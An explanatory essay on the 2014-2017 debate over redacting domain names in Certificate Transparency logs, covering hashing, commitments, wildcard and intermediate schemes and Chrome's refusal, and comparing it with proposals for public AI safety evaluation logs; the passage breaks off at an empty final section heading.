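# Redaction in Certificate Transparency and the confidentiality of AI safety log entries

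## Certificate logs, hashes and AI safety logs

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. From 2014 to 2017, certificate issuers argued with browser makers over redaction, which would let a log entry leave out a private domain name, such as that of a company's internal server, as long as the entry showed that something was missing. Google refused to accept such entries in its Chrome browser. Sleevi (2016), in *Announcement*, set out the Chrome team's plan to require logging for every website certificate that browsers trust by default. Doug Beattie of GlobalSign, a certificate issuer, replied that redaction was "not supported - period".

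AI developers now face a similar argument. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends that they release the logs of their internal evaluations by default, with redaction and restricted access where needed. The paper predicts that many will object because of trade secrets, privacy and contamination (test questions leaking into the data that later models learn from). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) acknowledges that many details bearing on safety are "legitimately confidential". AI logs therefore raise the same question as certificates about how much a public record can omit before readers can no longer use it to check anything.

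### What a certificate does

A browser that opens www.example.com has to check that the server belongs to example.com, because someone on the network could be impersonating it. The server therefore presents a certificate, a file that ties a domain name to a public key. The matching private key stays on the site's server, and an impostor without it cannot complete the connection. A certificate authority (CA), a company that browsers trust to issue certificates, signs the file. The browser accepts the certificate if the signature traces back to a CA on its built-in list.

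Before signing a certificate, the CA has to check that the applicant controls the domain. *Certificate Transparency*, from certificate.transparency.dev, describes one method that uses the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. The CA gives the applicant a random value, the applicant adds it to the domain's DNS records, and the CA looks it up there.

Any certificate authority (CA) on the browser's list can issue a certificate for any website, so one weak CA is enough to expose everybody. Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, compares the arrangement to "a castle with 150 doors". Misissuance means issuing a certificate to someone not entitled to it, or in breach of the issuing rules. Someone who has a misissued certificate and its private key, and can intercept traffic, can pose as the site and read what visitors send. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized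 issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how hackers broke into the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011 and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates, which led to the creation of Certificate Transparency (CT).

A CA can also issue a certificate to the wrong person without any apparent fault of its own. In September 2026 attackers took over the registries that run the country domains of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa (.gh, .sl and .as). They changed DNS records and obtained certificates for several Google domains and other organisations' domains. *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (Google, 2026) found no reason to think the CAs had done anything wrong, since they had checked DNS records that the attackers controlled.

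### One certificate from request to alert

Suppose the owner of example.com wants a certificate for www.example.com. The owner generates a key pair, sends the public key to a CA with a signing request, and passes the DNS check.

Before issuing a certificate, the CA prepares a precertificate, which contains everything the final certificate will contain plus a "poison extension" that makes browsers reject it. The CA needs the precertificate because the final certificate has to carry a receipt from a log, and a log gives a receipt only for something it has already received.

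Under the original specification, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the CA's signature on a precertificate also counts as a binding intent to issue the certificate, and misissuing the precertificate counts as misissuing the certificate itself. A CA that logs a bad precertificate therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that it never issued the final certificate.

Next the CA sends the precertificate to several logs. Anyone with the technical capacity can run a log, and Cloudflare and the CA Let's Encrypt both do. The log's server checks that the signature leads back to a known CA, which keeps out spam and identifies the CA responsible for each entry. It then returns a signed certificate timestamp, a receipt in which the log operator promises to add the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours. During that interval, a misissued certificate can be in use before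 anyone can find it in the log. The interval is shrinking because logs of a newer design must add entries within one minute, according to *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced that Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs completely by the end of February 2026 and write only to the newer kind.

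After receiving the receipts, the CA embeds them in the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the owner, who installs it on the server.

When a visitor opens www.example.com in Chrome, the browser checks the CA's signature and counts the certificate's receipts. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires embedded receipts from two different logs for a certificate that lasts 180 days or less, and from three for a longer one. The receipts must come from at least two log operators. A certificate that doesn't meet these requirements fails the check. A careless or dishonest operator acting alone therefore cannot get an unlogged certificate past Chrome.

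A monitor is anyone who reads a public log to look for entries that should not be there. In practice, it is usually a program or a subscription service. It has to download every entry, even to watch a single domain, because a log operator cannot prove that a search returned all the matches. Suppose the owner of www.example.com subscribes to a monitor and gets an expected alert about the site's new log entry. A week later, a second alert arrives, for a certificate from a CA the owner has never dealt with. The owner can then demand that the CA revoke it and can warn the browser makers.

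All of this depends on the domain owner recognising the entry. Good and bad certificates look alike to most readers, and the log cannot detect the difference. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* makes the stronger claim that only the domain owner can verify that a certificate was not misissued. The owner needs to see the name to do that, but some CAs proposed hiding it.

Outsiders can sometimes spot a suspect certificate too, as a case from 2025 shows. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public DNS service that Cloudflare operates. Fina later described them as internal tests in which somebody had entered the IP addresses wrongly. The certificates were in public logs the whole time. Cloudflare, which runs a monitor for its own customers, missed them because its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued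 to IP addresses and its staff could not keep up with the volume of entries by hand. Two outsiders' reports to its vulnerability programme then went astray. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, described the problem publicly on 3 September 2025, reasoning that the certificates' holders had very probably never shown control of so well-known an address. Zhang had no inside knowledge, but could see that something was wrong because the logs showed the full address and Zhang knew what it was.

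Open entries also help after an attack. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates*, reported that after Google blocked the certificates for its own domains in the registry hijacks, it used the logs to find other victims, including several leading global brands. The news site iTnews compared the logs with Chrome's block list and counted 32 unauthorised certificates, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*. The CAs issued all of them between 22 and 27 September.

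### Hashes and append-only logs

CT logs use hashes to guard against an operator quietly deleting an entry. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a document. CT logs use SHA-256, which turns a document of any length into 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the document gives a completely different hash. The hash is easy to compute, but it is infeasible to recover the document from it unless one can guess the document.

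Take a log with four entries. The operator hashes each entry, giving A, B, C and D, and then hashes these in pairs until one value is left:

- AB = hash(A, B)
- CD = hash(C, D)
- root = hash(AB, CD)

This structure is a Merkle tree. The operator signs and publishes the root at regular intervals. If somebody later alters the second entry, B changes, which changes AB and therefore the root, and anyone who kept the old signed root can see the mismatch. To prove that the first entry is in the tree, the operator supplies only B and CD. The checker hashes the entry, combines the result with B and then with CD, and compares the outcome with the signed root. For a log with a billion entries, such a proof takes about 30 hashes. A second short proof shows that a newer tree contains an older one unchanged. The log is "append-only" in the sense that entries can be added, but nobody can remove or rewrite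 them undetected. An operator might still try to show different trees to different people, but anyone who compares the conflicting signed roots has proof of misconduct.

The tree preserves a false entry as faithfully as a true one, and transparency.dev warns that "Lies can also be recorded in logs". The tree also does not reveal an event that nobody submitted, since a log with an omission is just as consistent as a complete one. CT deals with omissions by having browsers require receipts. A CA can skip the logs, but Chrome will then reject the certificate. Where no software requires receipts, completeness depends on submitters choosing to log. Fina logged its certificates for 1.1.1.1 even though most programs that look up DNS addresses do not ask for receipts and Chrome does not include Fina among its trusted CAs. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one".

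### Salts and commitments

An author can also publish the hash of a document and keep the document private, a use of hashes that matters more for confidential records. Suppose an AI developer runs a safety test that ends in either "pass" or "fail" and publishes only the hash of that word. The hash doesn't hide the result, because anyone can hash both words and see which one matches.

The remedy is a salt, random data added to a document before hashing. The developer picks 32 random bytes, appends them to "fail", hashes the result and keeps the salt secret. To test the guess "fail", an outsider now also has to guess the salt, which has 2^256 possible values, far more than any computer could try. The developer can later publish the word and the salt, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

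A hash published in this way is a commitment: it fixes a document now so that the author can reveal it, and others can check it, later. Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues (2017), in *Certificate Transparency with Privacy*, who wanted to use commitments for private names in CT logs, define the two properties that make one work:

- **Hiding:** it is computationally hard to determine the content from the commitment alone.
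- **Binding:** it is computationally hard to open the commitment to any content other than the original.

In the example, the salt provides hiding, which fails if the salt leaks or is short enough to guess. The hash function provides binding. To claim later that the result was "pass", the developer would need to find another salt that, joined to that word, produces the hash already published, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that. If the commitment is in an append-only log, readers also know when the developer made it, so the developer cannot present a report written in June as the one from March.

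### What an AI safety log would hold

An AI safety log is an append-only public record of a developer's safety evaluations, decisions and incidents. An evaluation entry might identify the model, the test, the date and the result. A release decision entry would record who approved the model and on what evidence, and an incident entry would describe what went wrong and how the developer responded.

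No full log of this kind is in general use, though there are proposals and partial examples, such as Anthropic's vulnerability ledger. Developers typically publish a system card, a report on a new model that includes its safety tests. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, objects that outsiders cannot confirm that the system the inspectors tested is the one the public uses, or that the test transcript is complete. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, proposes that developers publish an identifying hash with every deployed version of a model and record test runs in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

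The word "log" has other uses in this field. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* discusses logs from individual evaluations, which an AI safety log might contain or commit to by hash. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a chained, hashed ledger, much like a CT log, for the transactions and decisions of AI agents at work. The ledger is meant for tracing a harmful outcome to the decision that caused it, whereas an AI safety log covers the developer's conduct.

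The cryptography used for certificate logs transfers easily to safety records, but safety records are harder to check. A certificate has a fixed format, and its subject can usually tell quickly whether it should exist. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. An entry reading "evaluation passed" could be authentic, correctly dated and unaltered without showing whether the test was any good. A developer could also leave a failed test out of the log without affecting how well its model works, whereas Chrome rejects certificates that have not been logged.

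## Ways to hide a domain name in a certificate log

A company might run a server at top.secret.example.com for staff on its private network. Their browsers still expect a certificate from a CA they trust, so the company gets one from a public CA. If browsers require logging, that CA has to publish the name. From 2014 to 2017, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, tried to specify a way to hide such names. A January 2017 draft by Rob Stradling of the CA Comodo and Eran Messeri of Google called their exposure an "unfortunate and potentially unnecessary privacy leak".

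Supporters of redaction reasoned that people who search logs for suspect certificates mainly need the registrable domain, the part of a name that an organisation registers. In top.secret.example.com, that part is example.com, so the log could omit the labels "top" and "secret" with little loss of security.

Any method of hiding a domain name must still let the browser verify the log's receipt. The log signs its receipt over the contents of the precertificate, which the browser never sees. The browser has to rebuild those contents from the final certificate and check the log's signature against the result, and a single wrong byte makes the check fail. If the CA logged a shortened name, the browser has to derive the same shortened name from the full one.

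### Wildcard certificates

A wildcard certificate can hide part of a domain name without a new standard. The CA issues a certificate for `*.secret.example.com` and logs that name. Browsers accept the certificate for any server whose name has one label in place of the asterisk, such as `top.secret.example.com`. The certificate and the log entry carry the same text, so the browser doesn't have to reconstruct a hidden name. A stranger reading the log sees "secret" but not "top". The owner of example.com can read the whole entry and, if it did not request the certificate, can tell immediately which servers are exposed.

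The asterisk in a wildcard certificate stands only for the complete leftmost label. A certificate for `*.example.com` covers topsecret.example.com but not top.secret.example.com, so a company using the second name can't hide "secret" without renaming the server. The rules for Extended Validation certificates, for which the CA also checks the applicant's legal identity, prohibit wildcards.

Companies that use wildcards are also tempted to copy one private key onto many machines. Kirk Hall of the CA Entrust warned of this in November 2017, in a message that Sleevi (2017) quotes in *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction*. A thief who broke into one server could then impersonate hundreds. The company could instead get a separate wildcard certificate, with its own key, for every server, but Hall thought thousands of identical-looking certificates would be very hard to manage. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction*,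 a summary of the arguments on both sides, replies that each certificate has its own serial number, so software can tell them apart.

### Question marks in place of labels

The IETF group's first design hid both labels by replacing them with question marks. Under the March 2016 version of the draft, the CA logs `?.?.example.com`. It must not log `top.?.example.com`, because the draft requires it to hide every label to the left of a hidden one. In the final certificate, the CA includes the full name and the number of labels it replaced, which is 2 here.

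The browser reads the number, swaps the two leftmost labels for question marks, deletes the field that held the number and tests the log's signature. To do this, it has to take apart a binary file and encode it again so that every byte matches the log's copy. In March 2017 Andrew Ayer, another participant in the working group, objected that a later proposal that worked the same way "imposes a high complexity cost" on browsers (quoted in Messeri, 2017, *Proposal to modularize pre certificate transformation*).

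A stranger who sees `?.?.example.com` in a log learns that someone has a certificate for a name two labels below example.com. The stranger can also see the issuing CA, the expiry date and the public key, because redaction doesn't change the rest of the entry. The domain's owner sees no more than that, but can still recognise its own certificates by their keys if it keeps a list of every public key it has sent to a CA. If an entry's key isn't on the list, the owner knows that somebody has a certificate it did not request, but can't tell whether the certificate covers a disused test machine or the payroll server.

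A question mark also fits any label, so a CA could log `?.?.example.com` once, collect the receipts, and then sign two certificates that differed only in their names, one for top.secret.example.com and another for vpn.office.example.com. The receipts would be valid for both. The IETF slides *State of Redaction* (March 2017) list this among the design's faults. An owner who learned the name behind an entry could not be sure it was the only one.

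### Hashed labels and how fast a stranger can guess them

In July 2016 a new version of the draft replaced the question marks with hashes. The CA takes the label and the key identifier, a short fingerprint of the certificate's public key, and hashes the two together:

- hidden "top" = "?" + hash(key identifier, "top")
- hidden "secret" = "?" + hash(key identifier, "secret")

With SHA-256, each hidden label becomes a question mark followed by 53 letters and digits. The log entry consists of two such strings and then example.com.

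The final certificate contains two lists of names, one in full and one with the hidden labels. The browser hashes each label in the full list and compares the hash with the label in the same position in the hidden list. It then deletes the full list and checks the log's signature on what is left. Deleting a field is much easier than rewriting one. The hashes also close the loophole for CAs, since each hash binds the CA to one label.

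The company that owns the domain can also use the hashes to identify the hidden name in an unfamiliar entry. It takes the key identifier from the entry, hashes it with each label the company uses, and looks for a match. If "payroll" matches, the company knows which server to investigate. Stradling and Messeri describe this as a benefit for the legitimate owner, though their draft contains a note to weigh its pros and cons.

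A stranger can run the same test, because the hash has no secret inputs. The key identifier is in the log entry, and most companies give their servers ordinary names that are easy to guess. The working group had encountered this problem before the first draft. In March 2014 Peter Bowen suggested replacing hidden labels with a checksum, so that mail.corp.example.com would appear as +6f993bb2.example.com. Stradling (2014) asked in reply how long an attacker would need to work out that the checksum stood for "mail.corp".

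In a reply to the hashed version, Manger (2016) estimated that if a company used eight-digit customer numbers as labels, a stranger could try all 100 million hashes in seconds. If "seconds" means ten, the stranger's computer manages ten million hashes a second and can try a list of a million common labels in a tenth of a second. One pass through the list tests both "top" and "secret", because the CA hashes each label separately with the same key identifier. If the draft had hashed the pair as a single unit, the stranger would have had to try a million times a million combinations, which would take about 28 hours at that speed.

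A long random label would withstand the attack, but few people name servers that way. Stradling and Messeri concede that hashing offers only "a thin layer of obfuscation" for predictable labels. They advise CAs to refuse requests to redact a label when hiding it would be futile.

### Where the CA puts the salt

Adding a salt to the hash is the usual defence against guessing, but its effect depends on whether the salt is in the log. Messeri's slides for the working group's November 2016 meeting, *Name Redaction & RFC6962-bis*, list both possibilities.

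If the CA puts the salt in the precertificate, the log shows hash(salt, "top"), hash(salt, "secret"), example.com and the salt itself. The browser does the same work as before, with the salt as one more input. The stranger can also read the salt from the entry and hash the whole list with it in a tenth of a second. The salt only stops the stranger from hashing the list once and using the results to look up the hidden labels of every certificate in every log. For 10,000 redacted certificates with different salts, the stranger has to hash the list 10,000 times, which takes about 17 minutes. The July 2016 draft already had most of this protection, because different keys have different identifiers. The owner can still test its own labels against an unfamiliar entry.

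Ayer proposed putting the salt only in the final certificate, and Manger recommended the same fix. The log then shows the two hashes and example.com. The browser finds the salt in the certificate, recomputes the hashes, removes the salt and the full names, and checks the signature. Without the salt, the stranger can't test the list of a million labels against the hashes. The CA needs a new salt for every certificate, or anyone who obtained one certificate could use its salt to guess the names hidden in the others.

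An owner who requested the certificate has the salt and can confirm that the entry is the right one. Without the salt, an owner who did not request it can't test the hashes and learns no more from them than from question marks, although the hashes do prevent the CA from later claiming that the entry was for another name. To find out the name, that owner has to get the certificate from the CA, from whoever requested it or from the server that uses it.

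### The commitment scheme of 2017

A salted hash whose salt stays out of the log is a commitment in all but name. Eskandarian, Messeri, Joseph Bonneau and Dan Boneh built a full scheme on this idea and spelled out what it should guarantee against each party. Their own example hides a single label. For top.secret.example.com it would work like this:

1. The company picks a random value r and computes C, a commitment to "top.secret". It sends the CA the name, C and r.
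2. The CA checks that C is correct and logs a precertificate that contains C and example.com.
3. The log returns a receipt that covers C and example.com.
4. The CA puts the full name and r in the final certificate.
5. The browser checks that C in the receipt is a commitment to "top.secret" with the random value r.

Someone reading the log learns only that a hidden name exists under example.com. The commitment C covers "top.secret" as one unit, so it also hides the number of labels. Because the commitment is binding, a dishonest CA can't reuse the receipt for another name.

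Eskandarian and colleagues describe the overhead as very low. With a hash-based commitment, it would be 32 bytes for C and perhaps as many for r. The much larger figures in their paper are for a separate protocol for reporting a log that breaks its promises. If a browser holds a receipt for the company's certificate and finds that the log never added the entry, reporting this by handing over the certificate would reveal the private name and the user's visit.

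The protocol relies on logs keeping their entries in time order. In an example from the slides by Eskandarian and colleagues, the log's third entry has the timestamp 21 and its fourth has 27, while the browser holds a receipt stamped 25. The entry for that receipt should lie between those two, but they are adjacent, so it is missing. The browser sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the recipient that such a gap exists and reveals nothing else. Even the neighbouring timestamps have to stay secret, because the recipient could visit a suspected site and check whether its receipt fell in the gap. On a laptop, the proof took 5.0 seconds to generate and 2.3 seconds to verify, and it was 333 kilobytes long. Browsers would need it only in the rare cases where they found that a log had left out an entry, so it would not slow ordinary page visits. Logs would have to publish extra signatures,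 which add 480 bytes to each entry and 160 to each receipt in the more compact of two versions.

The scheme detects misissued certificates under hidden names by counting. The company tells its monitor how many private subdomains it has registered. If the company reports 400 but the log shows 401 entries, either somebody has obtained an extra certificate or the company has miscounted. The count does not show which entry is extra. A company with a complete list of its public keys could identify that entry, but would still not know the domain name in it.

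### Logging a restricted intermediate CA

CAs rarely sign website certificates with their main key. They use it to certify an intermediate CA, whose key signs the website certificates. A CA can restrict an intermediate to certain domain names, and browsers then reject any certificate the intermediate signs for other names. The March 2016 draft would let a CA log the restricted intermediate's certificate instead of the certificates the intermediate issues.

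For the company's server, the log would hold one entry for an intermediate that may issue certificates only under example.com. The draft requires the intermediate to carry a marker indicating that its certificates may go unlogged. Its restrictions must also name at least one domain and exclude all IP addresses. If only domain names were restricted, the intermediate could still issue certificates for any IP address, such as Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1.

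The browser doesn't have to rebuild hidden names, but before it treats a receipt as invalid, it must test the receipt against the server's certificate and then against every suitable intermediate above it. Anyone reading the log, including the company that owns example.com, can see that an intermediate for the domain exists, but not the names or number of the certificates below it. The log entry is a clear warning if the company did not ask for the intermediate. However, if the company did ask for it and somebody later misuses it to issue a certificate for the payroll server, the misuse will not appear in the log. Because the intermediate is restricted to example.com, the damage is confined to that domain.

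### What remains for the owner to check

The table compares what a stranger can learn about top.secret.example.com with what its owner can learn from the log about a certificate they did not request.

| Technique | Log entry | A stranger learns | The owner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildcard | `*.secret.example.com` | "secret" | Which group of servers it covers |
| Question marks | `?.?.example.com` | That two labels are missing | That an unrequested certificate exists |
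| Hashed labels | Two hashes and example.com | Any label it can guess | Any label it can guess |
| Salt in the precertificate | Two hashes, the salt and example.com | Any label it can guess, one certificate at a time | Any label it can guess |
| Salt only in the final certificate | Two hashes and example.com | That two labels are missing | That an unrequested certificate exists |
| Commitment | C and example.com | That a hidden name exists | That an unrequested certificate exists |
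| Restricted intermediate | An intermediate for example.com | That the intermediate exists | Nothing about single certificates |

The two right-hand columns are nearly the same because an owner who did not request a certificate has little more information about it than a stranger does. When labels are hashed, the owner's one advantage is that it can check them against a list of its own names. That advantage exists only if outsiders can't guess the names, and the list doesn't help when an attacker gets a certificate for a name the owner has never used, such as login-update.example.com.

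Better cryptography does not solve this problem. In the commitment scheme, whoever requests the certificate chooses r. If the certificate is fraudulent, the attacker chose r, so the domain owner, who most needs to open the commitment, cannot do so. Someone has to reveal the name to the owner, and the obvious candidate is the CA that issued the certificate, possibly by mistake.

Redaction would also have hidden less than its supporters hoped, because anyone who comes across the final certificate can submit it to a log with the full name, and nobody can then remove it. Mozilla noted that crt.sh, a search site for the logs, already listed redacted entries whose full certificates had been logged this way. Stradling and Messeri's advice to domain owners on keeping labels private included not using publicly trusted certificates for private domains.

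A CA could not hide the registrable domain either. An entry for `?.com` might belong to anybody, so the 2017 draft expected monitors to treat such entries as possibly misissued and allowed browsers to reject them. Mozilla gives the example of Contoso, an invented company that plans to launch a product at a new domain. If the certificate came from a CA with Contoso's name on it, anyone reading the log could link the domain to Contoso before the launch, even if the labels below that domain were redacted.

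### How redaction entered and left the standards process

CAs asked for redaction early. Laurie (2014) announced in *I-D Action* on 16 April 2014 that the draft successor to RFC 6962, the original CT specification, now covered restricted intermediates and hidden names. Laurie, an author of both documents, invited comments "especially [from] CAs that wanted this defined". Question marks stood for the hidden labels until July 2016, when hashes replaced them. A month later, Stradling and Messeri (2016) moved the hashed labels into a separate draft, *CT Domain Label Redaction*, so the main specification could go ahead without them.

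By then the group had designed several mechanisms without agreeing on what they were for. In slides from November 2016 that include the heading "Missing goals", Messeri wrote that the work began with "vague requirements" and gave top.secret.example.com as the only example. Messeri also reported that there was no agreement on what could be implemented and that CAs and browser makers were both unhappy, and asked people to come forward over lunch with situations that really require redaction.

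Slides from March 2017 list requirements under Bowen's name. Anyone with the full certificate must be able to derive the precertificate, and it should be possible to confirm that no other certificate matches it. Exposing one certificate should not help anyone reconstruct others. Question marks fail the unique-match requirement, and the unsalted hashes let a stranger recover names without any certificate. Bowen also states that only the domain's registrant at the time of issue knows whether a certificate should exist, but none of the requirements covers how that registrant would learn the hidden name.

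The same slides list three proposals still under consideration: the hashed labels, the commitment scheme and a new design by Bowen and Tarah Wheeler of the CA Symantec. Their design went back to something like the question marks, fixed the problem of several certificates sharing one precertificate, and added support for hiding IP addresses. This is the design Ayer criticised for its complexity, and Bowen accepted the criticism.

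Work on redaction then stopped. The IETF's minutes for 19 July 2017 list its status as "Proponents not active, on-hold". The separate draft expired two days later and, according to its page on the IETF site, never had any formal standing. The main draft had dropped both the restricted intermediate and the hidden labels, so neither had a current specification. Google's Chrome team had also decided not to accept redacted entries.

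Tadahiko Ito of SECOM, a Japanese company, tried to revive name redaction for makers of connected devices. In *Use of Name Redaction for Mass Devices*, Ito and Ramirez (2018) worry that a public log of certificates for surveillance cameras and network storage would give an attacker a searchable list of machines to recruit into a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. The log could also let competitors estimate how many units a manufacturer had shipped. Wildcards suit such devices badly, because every camera would hold the same private key. A restricted intermediate would keep millions of entries out of the logs, but the CA would have to set up new intermediates and browsers would have to support them. Hidden labels would be more flexible but much harder to implement. The draft claims only that they would make a list of devices less efficient to compile. As Mozilla pointed out, hidden labels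 would not conceal shipment numbers, because the log would still contain one entry per certificate.

Ito had already presented the case to the working group in November 2017. According to the minutes, some participants disputed that the problem existed, arguing that a public device belongs on public infrastructure and a private one can use a private CA. The chair gauged opinion in the usual IETF way, by asking those present to hum if they thought the IETF should work on redaction. Some hummed in favour and nobody hummed against, but a participant suggested taking the matter back to the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree rules for certificates. In *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction*, Stradling (2017) was willing to resume work on the expired draft if others volunteered to help and if there was first some progress on the policy concerns Google had raised in 2016.

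## Why Chrome refused redacted certificates

A standard for hiding labels would have been of little use if browsers rejected the certificates that followed it. In practice, Google decided whether those certificates would be accepted, because Chrome was then the only browser that checked for log receipts, according to Mozilla.

Google needed a redaction policy soon because Chrome was going to reject unlogged certificates that Symantec, then a large CA, issued from 1 June 2016. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) recounts that Symantec had issued test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, which led to this requirement. Some of Symantec's customers had been opting out of logging to keep their server names private. On 31 March, in *Policy Discussion*, Sleevi (2016) asked CAs, domain owners and monitors how much of a name, if any, a log entry could leave out.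 The discussion did not cover Extended Validation certificates. Chrome did not allow redaction for those and had no plans to.

### Five proposed rules

The simplest rule was to allow no redaction. Every name in a publicly trusted certificate would be public, and anyone could search the logs for phishing sites as well as for misissuance. The DNS lets a domain's holder set policy for the names below it, and Sleevi acknowledged that this rule would override the holder.

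Sleevi listed unlimited redaction only to dismiss it, since a CA could then hide even the registrable domain by logging `*.?.com`.

Under the compromise, a CA would have to show the two labels directly before the public suffix, the ending under which people register names, such as com or co.uk. It could hide any labels to the left of those two. For top.secret.example.com, it could log `?.secret.example.com` but not `?.?.example.com`. A company would have to move the names it wanted to hide into one branch of its domain, such as internal.example.com, and leave www and mail visible. Sleevi intended this inconvenience, because otherwise customers might treat redaction as the normal choice, or CAs might encourage them to.

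Andrew Ayer supported redaction but thought two labels was an arbitrary number. He argued that a division that used sub.example.com might also hire a contractor to run its mail server, and would then be just as puzzled by `?.sub.example.com`. He added that a CA that liked redaction could still hide as much as the rule allowed. Sleevi agreed with both points.

Ben Laurie, who also worked at Google, proposed leaving the matter to domain owners. An owner who saw an entry that hid too much could tighten its internal rules and ask the CA to revoke the certificate. Sleevi answered that revocation doesn't work, because browsers and most other programs that make secure connections can't be relied on to notice it. Laurie asked how any rule could work without revocation, since a CA was bound to hide too much eventually. Sleevi replied that Chrome could punish the CA by refusing all its redacted certificates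 or by no longer trusting it at all. That might deter CAs, but it is a clumsy remedy for an owner worried about one certificate, so it left Laurie's objection unanswered in that case.

Ayer's own proposal would have domain owners opt in to redaction through the DNS. A Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record is a DNS entry in which a domain owner names the CAs that may issue certificates for the domain. A new kind of CAA entry would permit redaction of any label to the left of the name it was set on. Setting it on internal.example.com, for example, would allow `?.internal.example.com` and `?.?.internal.example.com`. An owner with very good records of its own certificates could set it on example.com, and an owner who did nothing would get no redaction. Browsers wouldn't look up the record, but the owner's monitor could check log entries against the policy and raise an alarm when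 one broke it.

Within two days Sleevi was "extremely fond" of this approach. It made redaction a deliberate act by the domain owner, so a CA couldn't slip it into an order form. There were several practical difficulties:

- No rule yet obliged CAs to obey CAA records. Sleevi quoted a policy in which Entrust reserved the right to issue a certificate even if the record named only other CAs.
- Peter Bowen, who ran a CA, pointed out that many DNS providers could not store CAA records, including two of Google's own services.
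- A record on a lower name outranks one on the name above it, so the security team at example.com could not forbid redaction at internal.example.com. Ayer replied that the entry would at least show the team which administrators to ask, and Sleevi accepted this.
- CAs could rely on a domain check up to 39 months old. An outsider who found no record today could not tell whether one had existed when the CA looked.

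Ayer suggested addressing the last difficulty by comparing CAs statistically. A CA would deserve scrutiny if far more of its redacted entries lacked a record than other CAs' did. The comparison could expose a careless CA, but it could not show whether any single entry was legitimate.

Håvard Molland of Opera, another browser maker, suggested accepting redacted certificates only from servers at private network addresses. That would have kept redacted certificates off the public internet, but some companies use public addresses inside their own networks. Sleevi added that a domain name can resolve to both a private and a public address, so the same site might work only some of the time.

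### The case for redaction

Michael Klieman and Sanjay Modi of Symantec spoke for the customers who wanted redaction. These were banks, retailers and technology companies that used public certificates on staff websites and on test systems meant to match the real ones. Using the same CAs for everything simplified management and reduced mistakes. Many considered how they named their servers private.

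Both objected to the two-label compromise. Most of the names that Symantec's customers kept out of the logs sat directly under the registrable domain, like secret.example.com, and the compromise would have exposed them. To hide them, the companies would have had to rename servers and change every tool that used the old names. Klieman wanted Chrome to accept `?.example.com`, provided that CAs logged the full name by default and customers could choose how much to hide. Klieman argued that universal logging would come sooner this way because no company would have to rebuild anything. Large companies had been slow to adopt longer keys and the SHA-2 hash function, and Klieman expected renaming to take just as long.

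Sleevi replied that every other CA had managed those transitions and that many already logged everything in full. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews reported that Let's Encrypt had logged all 1.5 million of its certificates and would not redact even if the standard allowed it. Chrome extended the logging requirement to all CAs in April 2018, a date the CA DigiCert confirms, without accepting redaction. Chrome had earlier postponed the requirement, which Mozilla attributes partly to work on exemptions for organisations that manage their own CAs. Klieman was right that private names would cause delay, but redaction proved unnecessary.

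Bowen made a more principled argument based on the DNS, whose operators had taken steps to stop strangers from listing all the names in a domain. Few servers allowed anyone to download the whole list, and a DNS extension called NSEC3 made it harder to work out. A company could also make intranet.example.com visible only to computers on its own network. A public log would reveal the name of any server with a certificate despite these protections. Bowen thought owners should not have to expose more of their domains "just because they want security", and warned that some might leave internal sites unencrypted instead.

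Bowen also did not accept that companies could simply run a private CA. Staff bring their own phones, small firms have few technicians, and many programs carry their own lists of trusted CAs. Bowen knew of very large networks, shared by several organisations and physically cut off from the internet, that used public CAs because browsers and operating systems already trusted those CAs.

One reply to Bowen failed. Sleevi had suggested that a name stops being secret once people look it up, because DNS requests cross the network unencrypted. Eric Mill, a US government employee writing in a personal capacity, agreed and repeated the point. On 19 April Sleevi withdrew it, calling it a strawman that someone should have challenged, since engineers were already working to encrypt those requests. Mill answered that encryption was meant to protect users, not to conceal that a server exists. He described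 its purpose fairly, but that doesn't show that the names were public anyway.

Sleevi's better reply was that a company hides names in the DNS by configuring its own servers, but when a CA redacts a certificate, everyone else has to take the CA's word that the owner wanted it. CT exists largely because CAs had misjudged what owners wanted. This reply is compatible with Bowen's principle, since owners may still be entitled to privacy, but it rules out relying on the CA's word. Bowen himself agreed that the DNS was the ideal place for an owner to state its policy.

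Bowen also argued that refusing redaction would push companies towards wildcard certificates. A stranger learns as much from `?.example.com` as from `*.example.com`, but a wildcard does more damage if someone steals its key. Sleevi and Hoffman-Andrews accepted that some companies would switch, but preferred that outcome because a company that chose a wildcard would bear the risk itself, whereas redaction made the logs less useful to everyone. Sleevi added that a domain owner could already restrict wildcards with a CAA record but had no similar way to restrict redaction. Bowen was right about what strangers learn, but he had no answer on who should bear the consequences of hiding names.

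Hoffman-Andrews's one doubt was that a strict rule might drive employers to install private CAs on their staff's computers, which would also give them the technical means to read employees' private browsing. Sleevi responded that employers could already do this on machines they owned, and that phone makers were making it harder on personal devices. Tom Ritter was not fully persuaded, because installing new software on every machine takes effort, while an employer whose CA is already installed only has to change a firewall setting.

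### Cameras, cars and managed computers

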